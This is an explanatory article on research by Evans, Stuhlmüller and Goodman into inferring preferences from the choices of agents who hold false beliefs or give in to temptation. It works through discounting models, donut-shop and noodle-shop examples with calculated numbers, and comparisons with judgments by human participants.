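# Inferring the Preferences of Ignorant and Time-Inconsistent Agents

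## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference inference means working out what a person values from their choices. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and social networks infer them from clicks when choosing the next post to show. Between 2015 and 2017, Owain Evans, at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on the problem with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford University. Most methods at the time treated people as nearly rational, so they took whatever a person chose most often, allowing for some noise, to be what that person wanted most. The three researchers built models that also allow for false beliefs, temptation, procrastination and short-sighted planning.

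The standard example in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) is a man who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program with a month of data on him will correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow. If it infers that he values smoking above quitting, it will be wrong about what he wants, but its predictions will still be right. This mistake hardly matters to a tobacconist planning next week's stock, but it matters a good deal if the program is supposed to act on the man's behalf, because it will keep him supplied with cigarettes.

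### Utility, policy and noisy choice

A utility function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the agent values it. ("Agent" here means anything that chooses, such as a person, a robot or a dot in a computer maze.) A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet. The smoker's policy is easier to infer from his behavior than his utility function is. Evans and colleagues wanted the utility function because, as they explain in the slides for their conference talk, utilities are the lasting cause of behavior, while any particular behavior also depends on circumstances. If the shops ran out of cigarettes, the smoker's old policy would not predict what he would do, but his utilities would still influence it. They also note that people often act on preferences they could not report in numbers, as when they drive or plan a detailed holiday.

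To get from choices to utilities, one needs an assumption about how utilities produce choices. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the true utility function for good. Researchers therefore usually assume softmax choice, in which the agent picks better options more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

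P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

The parameter α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α goes to infinity it becomes a perfect maximizer.

The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, illustrates the rule with Tom, who is choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal has a utility of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The expected utility is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one. A perfect maximizer would always choose the French restaurant. A softmax agent with α = 1 chooses it about 89% of the time, and one with α = 3 about 99.8% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the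 product of α and the gap in utility, so a small gap with little noise can produce the same probabilities as a large gap with a lot of noise.

Tom makes one choice and is done. Most behavior worth learning from is a chain of choices, each of which alters what is available next, and the usual model for that is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards or costs along the way. Golf makes a good illustration. The state includes the position of the ball and the current score, an action is a club and a type of shot, the outcome of a difficult shot is uncertain, and every stroke costs one. In an MDP the value of an action has two parts, what it brings now and what the agent can expect afterwards:

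EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + expected value of EU(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The second term includes the agent's later choices, so to plan, the agent must predict its own future behavior, and that prediction may be wrong.

An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, but an agent in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, may not. Instead it has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and it updates this belief by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Someone who walks across town to a shop without knowing whether it is open is in a POMDP. Anyone watching has to guess both what the walker wants and what the walker believes.

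### Running the planner backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward or utility function from observed behavior, the reverse of planning, which derives behavior from a utility function. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard formulation in MDPs, assuming that the observed behavior is optimal. They derived three algorithms, two for when the observer knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a limited number of observed trajectories.

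In every case, Ng and Russell faced a problem they call degeneracy, which means that many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, since an agent that cares about nothing can do no better by acting differently. To choose among the possible rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. A computer can find such a reward efficiently, but real people's rewards may not maximize this margin.

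Bayesian inverse planning handles the ambiguity differently. Instead of picking one reward function, the observer keeps a probability for each candidate. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed the approach as a theory of how people understand each other. Their observer starts with a prior, a probability for each goal the agent might have. A softmax planner supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with a given goal would have taken the observed steps. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that everything sums to one gives the posterior:

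P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of "aliens" moving around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with walls and three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 such stimuli, participants judged as if the aliens took efficient paths to their goals. While an alien's path was equally short for goals A and B, participants split their ratings between the two. Once it took a step past the wall toward A, they judged that A was the goal.

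Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model, and the comparison bears directly on the smoker. They give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. A model in which she has a single fixed goal can explain this only by treating much of her behavior as noise. One richer model allows her goal to change along the way, so she may have changed her mind. Another allows an errand before the final destination, so she may have gone to post a letter. The model with changing goals matched people's judgments best in that first experiment. A detour that looked like noise under one set of hypotheses therefore had a reason under another. All these models still assumed an agent that knows its surroundings and plans well apart from random slips. Baker and colleagues had expanded the list of possible goals, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman later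 enriched the planner, the process that turns a utility function into behavior.

### A small inference with numbers

Suppose a diner chooses between curry and salad on four evenings and picks curry, curry, salad, curry. Before seeing these choices, an observer considers two utility functions equally likely. One assigns 1 to curry and 0 to salad, and the other assigns the reverse. Under softmax choice with α = 1, the diner picks the preferred meal with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the other meal with probability 0.27.

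| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of the four choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers curry | 0.50 | 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.105 | 0.88 |
| Prefers salad | 0.50 | 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.014 | 0.12 |

The four meals favor the curry hypothesis by about 7.4 to 1. The salad only cancels out the evidence from one of the three curries. To predict the fifth evening's meal, the observer averages over both hypotheses and gets a 68% chance of curry.

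The result depends on both assumptions. An observer who started with odds of 10 to 1 on salad would still favor salad after the same four meals, with a posterior of about 0.42 for curry. Under the original prior, if α were 3, the posterior for curry would rise above 0.99, because a careful chooser's choices reveal more. If α were 0, the meals would provide no information. An observer doesn't know a stranger's α in advance, so a fuller analysis puts a prior on α too and infers it together with the utilities.

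### Random and systematic error

The inference used for the diner can also be applied to a smoker who chooses each day whether to smoke and does so 30 days in a row. One candidate utility function assigns 1 to abstaining and 0 to smoking, and the other does the reverse. With α = 1, each day he smokes multiplies the odds that he prefers smoking by e, so 30 days multiply them by roughly ten trillion, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior.

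More noise does not help. If the smoker prefers abstaining, a softmax agent's probability of smoking on a given day is below one half at any α above zero, and exactly one half at α = 0. The hypothesis that he wants to quit therefore fits best at α = 0, where the probability of smoking on all 30 days is still only about one in a billion. Softmax noise can explain the diner's occasional salad because that error is rare and has no consistent direction, but the smoker makes the same error every day. Under this model, the better explanation is that he prefers to smoke.

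The textbook distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A badly aimed throw or a misjudged sound may be a random error. Systematic errors are predictable, like those of a student who always plans to finish early but finishes just before the deadline. The textbook also notes that a large error in one part of life does not imply erratic behavior elsewhere. The smoker may choose his lunch, his route to work and his pension fund sensibly. If a model sets his α near zero to keep the hypothesis that he wants to quit, and applies the same α to everything he does, it will predict that he picks his lunch almost at random.

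The textbook acknowledges that ordinary rational models are more flexible than they look, since they permit any utility function and any starting beliefs, and much apparent folly turns out to be a sensible response to bad information. But bad information doesn't explain why Fred, the textbook's example of a smoker, keeps smoking. He is fully informed about the health effects and knows from experience what the cravings are like. Nor can a rational model explain his smoking by a passing belief, just before each cigarette, that it is worth it, because a rational agent revises its beliefs only on new observations. A craving changes what Fred wants without telling him anything new about the world.

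One can also deny that there is any error, and say that Fred's smoking proves he prefers to smoke, whatever he says about quitting. But a wish to quit can also show in what people do. The textbook's list of systematic errors includes people who keep smoking while they use nicotine patches and throw their cigarettes away, and a steady preference for smoking does not explain the patches. This seems a good answer for people who do such things. It is weaker for someone who only says he would like to stop, and the 2016 paper does not describe its smoker as doing anything to quit.

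Evans and colleagues therefore infer a person's errors along with their preferences. They start with a prior over possible agents, which differ in their utilities, starting beliefs, noise level α, and whether and how they undervalue delayed rewards (hyperbolic discounting, the paper's model of temptation). They calculate how probable the observed actions would be for each agent, then use Bayes' rule to get a posterior over agents. The prior includes the perfectly consistent agent, so the method does not presume that people are biased. However, considering more kinds of agent often makes the answer less certain, because more of them fit the same few actions.

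### The people and the grant

Evans had worked on inverse planning before the project began. He and Goodman co-wrote *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), which modeled how an onlooker can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another. Evans then studied preferences over combinations of goods with Leon Bergen and Joshua Tenenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A bicycle frame is worth little without wheels, so a choice between the two reveals little unless the observer knows what the person already owns. Their paper, *Learning Structured Preferences*, used the same softmax likelihood and tested it against the judgments of 480 people recruited online. Participants appeared to recognize goods that are useful only together, but the study found no sign that they made the finer distinctions in the economists' models.

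Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, combined these lines of work. One chapter covers combinations of goods, and another covers people with false beliefs or inconsistent plans, whom Evans represents as short computer programs. The thesis also distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones, which matters whenever someone chooses based on bad information.

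The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, provided most of the money for the next stage. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, gives the recommended amount as $227,212 and the project's title as "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". The US Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also supported the Stanford side. The main paper appeared in 2015, and Evans presented it in February 2016 at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. A companion workshop paper on short-sighted planners, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, dates from the fall of 2015. Work on the textbook started in the spring of 2016, and some chapters are dated as late as June 2018.

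According to its summary, the project was to include tests on real-world data and a comparison between the algorithms' inferences and people's own judgments about their preferences. The summary also raised the question of whether an AI system could learn all of human values this way. The two papers used only small invented scenarios. For the main paper, the researchers recruited a few hundred people online to judge what a character on a map wanted, not what they wanted themselves. Evans and colleagues called that paper a first step and said the priorities for further work were more realistic domains and a better standard of comparison than onlookers' judgments.

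## The agent who gives in to temptation at the donut store

To account for errors like the smoker's, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman needed a planner that errs predictably. They found one in research on time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later abandoning it without having learned anything new. In their talk slides, they give the example of someone who goes to bed wanting to get up early but wants to sleep in when morning comes.

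### Hyperbolic discounting

A person who discounts the future gives a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a reward at delay d is

1/(1 + kd)

where k sets how strongly the person discounts. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 and $110. With k = 1 and delays counted in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only 110/2 = 55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. If both payments move 30 days into the future, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the agent would rather wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, the choice is again between 100 and 55, and the agent switches to the $100. Any k above 0.1 produces this reversal.

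The agent switches because its discount curve is steep at first and then flattens. The slides show a hyperbola that loses two thirds of its height over the first period but only about a fifth between the fourth and the fifth. They also show an exponential curve, the standard one in economics, which loses half its height in every period. Because that fraction is constant, an exponential discounter's ranking of two dated rewards never changes as they come closer, so it can be very impatient and still keep to its plans.

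Exponential discounting doesn't explain impatience over short delays well, though. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1% more about his well-being today than tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, he would give his well-being a year from now a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, so he would care roughly 40 times as much about today. They argue that nobody is that impatient, so even slight impatience over a single day is evidence against exponential discounting.

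"Inferring the Preferences of Ignorant and Time-Inconsistent Agents" traces hyperbolic discounting to psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s. One of them, George Ainslie, studied self-control in pigeons in 1974 and later wrote about the same conflicts in people. In 1968 the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used a simpler formula to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. David Laibson applied it to conflicts within one person in his 1994 dissertation, and the subject then became established in economics. The formula gives a reward received now a weight of 1 and a reward at delay d a weight of βδᵈ. The parameter δ represents ordinary long-run discounting, and a β below 1 further reduces the weight of every reward that is not immediate, which economists call present bias.

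*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example that uses work instead of money. If asked on February 1, almost anyone would choose to do seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15. But when April 1 comes, most people would put the work off until April 15.

Evans and colleagues used the psychologists' hyperbolic discount function. O'Donoghue and Rabin reported that by 2015 many economists thought the β-δ formula described people better, because nearly all the inconsistency concerns what happens right now. O'Donoghue and Rabin also admitted that there is little direct evidence comparing the two formulas.

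Both formulas discount utility, so the $100 and $110 stand for two pleasures. Someone with savings can spend money today no matter when the next payment arrives, so their choice between dated payments reveals nothing about their impatience. Food and drink make better examples. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe an experiment in which thirsty people strongly preferred a drink now to a larger one in five minutes. The same people were much more patient when the drinks were 20 and 25 minutes away, so a preference can reverse within about 20 minutes.

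### Predicting one's own choices

The discount curve does not settle what an agent will do when one choice leads to another, because its plans also depend on how it predicts its own later choices. Evans and colleagues add a delay d to the choice rule C and to expected utility:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

When the agent actually acts, d is 0. When it imagines a situation three steps ahead, d is 3, and it discounts the rewards there accordingly. Setting k to 0 gives back the consistent agent. The one remaining question is how the agent predicts a′, its next action in the imagined state s′, and the two types of agent differ only in this term:

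- A Naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1).
- A Sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0).

The Naive agent assumes that its future self will evaluate options using delays measured from today. The Sophisticated agent knows that the delay will be zero when it reaches s′, and it uses that delay to predict its choice there. It still values the result of that choice at delay d + 1, because it measures the delay to the reward from the present. The two agents are therefore equally impatient, but only the Sophisticated agent foresees how its impatience will affect its later choices.

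O'Donoghue and Rabin took this distinction from earlier work by Strotz and Pollak, and think real people are a mixture. People who check into alcohol clinics or join Christmas savings clubs are restricting their own later choices, which makes sense only if they expect to choose badly. Yet people also repeatedly predict that they will start a diet tomorrow. Ericson and Laibson add that few people buy pure commitment on the open market, and that in most experiments people will pay nothing for it. Exceptions include a study of rickshaw drivers in India, in which about a third gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week in return for payments that depended on staying sober.

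Evans and colleagues illustrate Naive and Sophisticated agents on a small map of streets and places to eat. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest route toward the Vegetarian Cafe, passes close to a donut store and ends up eating there. An identical donut store is slightly nearer to where she started, so her route was poor whichever food she preferred. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated. She foresees that she would end up with a donut on Alice's route, so she takes a longer route to the cafe. If the longer route didn't exist, Beth would either go straight to the nearer donut store or, if she valued the cafe enough, walk past the temptation, having correctly predicted that she would resist it.

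### The walk in numbers

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Let k = 1 and ignore noise. A donut worth D = 10 is three steps from the start. A cafe meal worth V = 20 is five steps away, on a path that passes the donut store's door. A detour that avoids the door reaches the cafe in six steps. On the direct path, the two meals have these discounted values:

| Steps left to the donut | Donut | Cafe |
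|---|---|---|
| 3 (start) | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 (door) | 10.00 | 6.67 |

At the start, the Naive agent evaluates its future choice at the door with d = 3. It predicts that it will walk on to the cafe, because the cafe is worth 20/6 ≈ 3.33 and the donut 10/4 = 2.5. It sees no reason to take the detour, which is worth only 20/7 ≈ 2.86. One step from the door, the two meals are worth the same, but at the door the donut is worth 10 and the cafe meal 6.67.

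The Sophisticated agent evaluates the choice at the door with d = 0 and predicts that it would take the donut. This rules out reaching the cafe by the direct path, worth 3.33. The remaining options are the donut, worth 2.5 from the start, and the cafe by the detour, worth 2.86, so the agent takes the detour.

Foresight can lead to a worse outcome. In an example from the online textbook chapter *Sophisticated present bias*, a filmgoer with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can see an acceptable film today (worth 6), a good one next week (10) or a great one in two weeks (16). The Naive filmgoer plans to wait for the great film but gives in after a week and sees the good one. The Sophisticated filmgoer foresees that he would also give in next week, and because the good film is worth only 5 to him today, he sees the acceptable film at once. An observer who took this choice at face value would conclude that he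 liked the acceptable film best. Self-knowledge can make a person's behavior a worse guide to their tastes, especially when the reward comes first and the downside later.

### From the walk back to the preference

An observer who knows the agent's type and its k can reverse the arithmetic. Suppose the Naive agent sets out for the cafe and stops for a donut. It set out because V/6 was greater than D/4, so V is more than 1.5D. It stopped because D was greater than V/3, so V is less than 3D. The walk therefore implies

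1.5D < V < 3D

The Sophisticated agent's detour implies that V/7 is greater than D/4, so V is more than 1.75D. The agent also had to expect to give in at the door, since otherwise it would have taken the shorter path, so V is again less than 3D:

1.75D < V < 3D

If V is between 1.5D and 1.75D, the Sophisticated agent does not think the detour is worth the extra step and goes straight to the donut store. The Naive agent makes the same moves but believes it is going to the cafe, so an observer cannot tell from the path which type the agent is.

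The lower bound for the Naive agent depends on knowing that it set out for the cafe. With only one donut store, someone who had wanted a donut all along would take the same three steps. Suppose the second donut store on the map is two steps from the start, away from the cafe. Someone who wanted a donut from the beginning would have gone there. The Naive agent didn't, so V/6 must be greater than D/3, which narrows the range for V to between 2D and 3D.

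Evans and colleagues also have to infer the noise level, the agent's type and k, starting from uniform priors. Their model infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, but not much more. Like the range of 1.5D to 3D, this conclusion sets a lower and an upper limit, and it rests on the same two facts, that she set out for the cafe and that she stopped at the donut store. The limits are less exact here because a noisy agent sometimes chooses an option it ranks lower.

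Beth's detour fits the model well only if the cafe's value and k are in balance. If the cafe is worth little, no value of k explains the detour well, because she would have gone directly for a donut. If it is worth a great deal compared with k, she could have walked past the donut store without giving in. In the illustration, too, the detour requires V to lie between D(1 + 6k)/(1 + 3k) and D(1 + 2k). That range runs from 1.6D to 2D when k = 0.5, and from about 1.86D to 5D when k = 2. If k is below 1/6, no value of V produces the detour.

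These ranges also depend on the assumed discount curve. Under the β-δ formula with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the Naive agent's walk implies that V lies between D and 2D. A cafe worth 2.5 donuts would fit the hyperbola with k = 1 but not this β-δ curve, and we can't tell from one walk which curve is right.

Beth may also take the detour because she finds resisting temptation itself unpleasant, as in theories that Ericson and Laibson describe. The paper's model leaves out this possibility. She could be certain that she would walk past the donuts and still prefer a street without them. Her preferences would then be consistent, and the upper limit of 3D would no longer hold.

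Unlike those in the earlier illustration, each restaurant in the paper has an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later, so a food can be tempting even when the alternative is equally close. Suppose that k = 1 and that a donut gives a utility of 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, while a cafe meal gives 2 and then 6. Without discounting, the totals are 4 for the donut and 8 for the cafe meal. With discounting, the agent prefers the cafe from three steps away, by 1.7 to 1.3, but prefers the donut on arrival, by 7 to 5. An observer inferring what the agent values must therefore also separate immediate from delayed utility.

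### Two donuts and one cafe

A single walk has many possible explanations, so Evans and colleagues also gave their model three visits by the same agent. The agent eats at the donut store twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that it prefers the cafe, even though the agent eats at the donut store more often. Most people who judged the same visits also thought the agent preferred the cafe.

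This result depends on the detour. An agent that prefers the cafe but is tempted by donuts will sometimes eat donuts and sometimes take a longer route to avoid them, so one set of preferences explains all three visits. An agent that simply prefers donuts has no reason to take a long route to a cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of future choices vague. In the smoker's case, the wrong model still predicted his behavior correctly, but here it gets the preference wrong and also predicts poorly.

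The result depends on how likely the observer thinks it is that the agent's choices are very noisy. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, the probability that the agent prefers the cafe rose above 0.59. As a simplified example, suppose a consistent agent values donuts at 20 and the cafe at 10, and each visit is a single softmax choice between them. With α = 0.1 (more noise), the agent goes to the cafe 27% of the time, so choosing it once in three visits is unsurprising. With α = 0.5 (less noise), it goes there less than 1% of the time. If the observer considers high noise unlikely, a cafe visit is therefore stronger evidence against a consistent preference for donuts.

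A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even. If the observer began with even odds, the three visits moved those odds to about 1.4 to 1, and a somewhat different prior could have reversed the conclusion. The example still shows that an observer who allows for temptation can reasonably infer a preference for the option chosen less often.

More varied data would help. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, economists separate present bias from long-run impatience by combining choices that involve an immediate reward with choices in which all the rewards are in the future. Studies of household finances do this with data on credit-card borrowing and retirement saving. Measuring how naive people are has proved harder, because it requires data on how they expected to behave. The same purchase of ice cream in small, expensive tubs could come from someone guarding against a binge or from someone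 who naively believes they will want only a little.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn against using present bias to explain too much. They think variation in how much people smoke is far more likely to come from differences in taste, prices and early peer pressure than from differences in present bias. An observer whose prior gave too much weight to temptation would wrongly infer that contented smokers want to quit.

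### Which self's preference counts

When Evans and colleagues conclude that an agent prefers the cafe, they mean that the cafe has the higher undiscounted utility. They are taking a position in a long dispute, because Alice ranks the cafe first at the start of the walk but the donut first at the door. The posterior describes both rankings equally well, so someone who only wanted to predict her lunch could use it without choosing between them. But in their slides, Evans and colleagues present their method as a way to help people overcome their biases, and a program that did this for Alice would have to favor one ranking.

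One argument for the undiscounted ranking is that it lasts longer. The hyperbola flattens with distance, so the further Alice is from both meals, the closer her ranking comes to the undiscounted one. She prefers the donut only when she is almost at the door. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a similar case for the "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now wish about their own future behavior. Beth's detour is another kind of evidence, because she accepted a longer walk to prevent her later self from choosing. The textbook counts time inconsistency as a bias because people find it hard to avoid, while a simple computer program can avoid it easily. This argument is the weakest, because showing that a consistent agent is easy to program does not show that consistency is good for Alice.

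Undiscounted utility also removes more discounting than the economists' criterion does. O'Donoghue and Rabin would set β to 1 and keep δ, so a person's consistent impatience still counts. Evans and colleagues remove all discounting, and their set of possible agents includes none with consistent impatience. The difference matters when the cafe is only slightly better. In the illustration, if V = 12 and D = 10, Alice prefers the donut at the start (2.5 to 2) and at every later step. Her undiscounted utility is still higher at the cafe, but she would prefer it only if she were more than nine steps from the donut. A program that steered her to the cafe would overrule every preference she had during the walk.

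Other economists dispute that the long-run self has any special authority. Ericson and Laibson write of "present-focused" preferences because the word "bias" implies a mistake. When someone plans to save next month and then spends the money, they see no obvious way to tell from the person's choices which decision was better. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard of welfare that never overrules a choice but sometimes can't rank two outcomes. Under another proposal, each moment's self counts as a separate person, and an outcome is better only if it is better from every self's point of view. John Beshears and colleagues argue, by contrast, that people's real interests can differ from what their choices reveal.

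Most of these standards agree on some cases. In another example from *Sophisticated present bias*, a Naive library user puts off a $10 fine until it has grown to $25. The user's self in every week would have preferred paying at once to this outcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin could base most of their 1999 conclusions on comparisons of this kind. Alice's lunch is harder to judge because she prefers the cafe when she sets out and the donut when she reaches the store's door. Claiming that she really prefers the cafe requires a judgment about which self to trust, and observing more of her walks would not settle that.

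## False beliefs about a closed noodle shop, and what human judges inferred

Alice and Beth know which restaurants are open, but real people often don't, and an observer rarely knows how much they know. If someone crosses town to a shop that turns out to be closed, the trip is still evidence that they wanted what the shop sells. Evans and colleagues therefore gave their agents beliefs that could be wrong. Other researchers had already inferred the preferences of agents with incomplete knowledge. The new question was how false beliefs combine with time inconsistency, since either can lead an agent to take the same route.

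### Adding beliefs to the agent

The agent now faces a POMDP, so it has a belief p(s) about the state of the world, which here means which places are open. An observation o changes this belief:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The last term is the probability of observing o if the state is s. Suppose a walker is 90% sure that a noodle shop is open, then sees from down the street that its windows are dark. If an open shop has dark windows 10% of the time and a closed one 80% of the time, his odds that the shop is open fall from 9:1 to 9:8, which leaves him about 53% sure. When he reaches the door and finds it locked, the probability he assigns to the shop being open drops to zero.

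To evaluate an action, the agent averages over the states it considers possible:

EU(a; p(s), o, d) = expected value of [U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + EU(a′; p(s | o), o′, d + 1)], with s drawn from p(s | o)

Here o′ is the next observation and a′ is the next action. The agent therefore plans how it would respond to what it might learn on the way, such as finding the door locked. Naive and Sophisticated agents still differ only in how they predict a′, so either type can also hold false beliefs.

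This agent learns perfectly from what it observes. Only its starting belief can be wrong, and seeing the locked door corrects it. The walker changes his plan at the noodle shop because he learns that it is closed, whereas Alice gives in to temptation at the donut store and abandons her plan without learning anything new.

The observer now has to infer five things together: the agent's starting belief, its utilities, its type (consistent, Naive or Sophisticated), its discount strength k and its noise level α. Evans and colleagues bounded each uniform prior and replaced the continuous quantities with a grid of values, so that a computer could assign a probability to every combination. An observer may therefore be unsure what the agent believes and what it likes, but still be fairly confident that if it believed one thing, it must have liked another.

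### One detour, three explanations

Beth's longer route to the Vegetarian Cafe leads past a Noodle Shop. Suppose the shop is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether the walker knows this. The walker may be Sophisticated and avoiding the donuts, or may choose so noisily that the route is weak evidence of their preferences. Or the walker may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed, and continued to the cafe as a second choice.

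The noodle explanation works only if the agent likes noodles and believed that the shop was open, and these two are linked in the posterior that Evans and colleagues computed. If the agent strongly believed that the shop was open, its route is most plausible when noodles have a high utility, since otherwise it would not have headed to the shop. If it did not believe this, the route is equally plausible whatever the utility of noodles.

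A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why. Carl never discounts, makes no random errors and doesn't care for donuts. Every step costs him 1. The cafe is worth 20 to him and is five steps away by the direct road. The long road takes six steps and passes the noodle shop after four. The direct road is therefore worth 20 − 5 = 15. If noodles are worth N and Carl gives the shop a probability p of being open, the long road is worth p(N − 4) + (1 − p)(20 − 6). He takes the long road if this is more than 15, which simplifies to

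N > 18 + 1/p

| Carl's belief that the shop is open | What noodles must be worth for him to take the long road |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 19 |
| 90% | more than 19.1 |
| 50% | more than 20 |
| 10% | more than 28 |
| 1% | more than 118 |
| 0% | no value is enough |

If Carl is certain that the shop is closed, noodles cannot be his reason for taking the long road, so the observer learns nothing about his taste for noodles. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that it's open, noodles could be his reason, but only if he likes them much more than the cafe. How readily an observer accepts this explanation depends on the observer's prior over utilities. If utilities can't exceed 30, noodles can explain the walk only when Carl thinks the chance that the shop is open is above 1/12, or about 8%. The fixed limits on the priors in the 2016 model have the same kind of effect.

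Watching more walks could show which explanation is right. If the shop has closed for good, Carl will take the direct road tomorrow, but Beth will make her detour again. If the donut store closes, Beth will have no reason to avoid the direct road. The difference matters for a program meant to help them, because Carl would benefit from knowing the shop's opening hours and Beth would not.

### Temptation as one explanation among several

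The model's conclusions in these examples seem sensible, but there is no fact about what a character on a map really wanted. Evans and colleagues therefore compared the model with human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple everyday situations.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups. One group saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's. Both groups had first seen two walks that suggested the character preferred the cafe, and they knew the character had accurate information. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, or that the cafe was too far. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the longer walk, or wanted to try the noodles. Participants rated temptation highest for Alice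 and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

This result shows that people recognize both patterns. It is weaker evidence that they would think of temptation unprompted, because the earlier walks made a plain preference for donuts less likely and the character's accurate knowledge ruled out a false belief. However, the researchers took the explanations from a pilot study in which people had described the same walks in their own words.

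The second experiment put the alternatives back. Participants saw one walk, with no earlier walks and no assurance that the character was well informed. In Alice's case, the two donut stores could now differ in quality, and in Beth's the Noodle Shop was closed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman sorted the answers into four categories, three of which correspond to properties of an agent in the model:

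| Explanation | Property in the model |
|---|---|
| False belief (Alice) | Gives the nearer donut store a probability below 0.15 of being open |
| False belief (Beth) | Gives the Noodle Shop a probability above 0.85 of being open |
| Preference (for example, for one donut store) | Assigns a higher utility to the farther donut store than to the nearer one |
| Temptation | Is Naive (Alice) or Sophisticated (Beth) |
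| Other | None |

One participant wrote of the closed Noodle Shop that the character ended up "settling for" the cafe, which matches the explanation that the character wanted noodles. For both walks, the model and the participants ranked the same three categories highest. False beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation.

According to Evans and colleagues, temptation scored lower because it fits the walk only within a narrow range of utilities. In the earlier illustration with k = 1, Beth's detour required the cafe to be worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much as a donut. If both utilities can be anything from 0 to 10, about 12% of the possible pairs allow the detour, and with k = 0.5 only about 6% do. An agent that is sure the Noodle Shop is open only has to like noodles best and donuts least. Ignoring the length of the walks, this is one of six possible rankings, or about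 17%. A hypothesis that predicts the walk for more of the possible utilities gets a higher score, even if a narrower one would fit equally well with the right utilities.

However, the agreement on the top three categories is a weak test, because there were only four categories and the fourth, "Other", held the explanations that match nothing in the model. Any model would tend to rank it last. Samples of this size also leave the order of the top three uncertain. If 30% of participants gave a certain explanation, the 95% margin of error would be about ±16 percentage points for Alice's walk and ±14 for Beth's.

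The model's scores and the human judgments are also different quantities. The model's score for a property is the average probability of the walk among agents with that property, rescaled so that the scores sum to one. It does not depend on how common such agents are. If the prior for the belief is uniform from 0 to 1, only 15% of agents are more than 85% sure that the Noodle Shop is open, but this does not lower the score for false belief. People who explain a stranger's walk probably do consider how often such mistakes happen. The categories also overlap, since someone can be wrong about the Noodle Shop and also wary of the donuts.

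The more useful result is that people who had to explain an odd route in their own words mostly mentioned beliefs, tastes and temptation. They rarely mentioned anything the model had no term for.

### Twenty-seven people out of fifty

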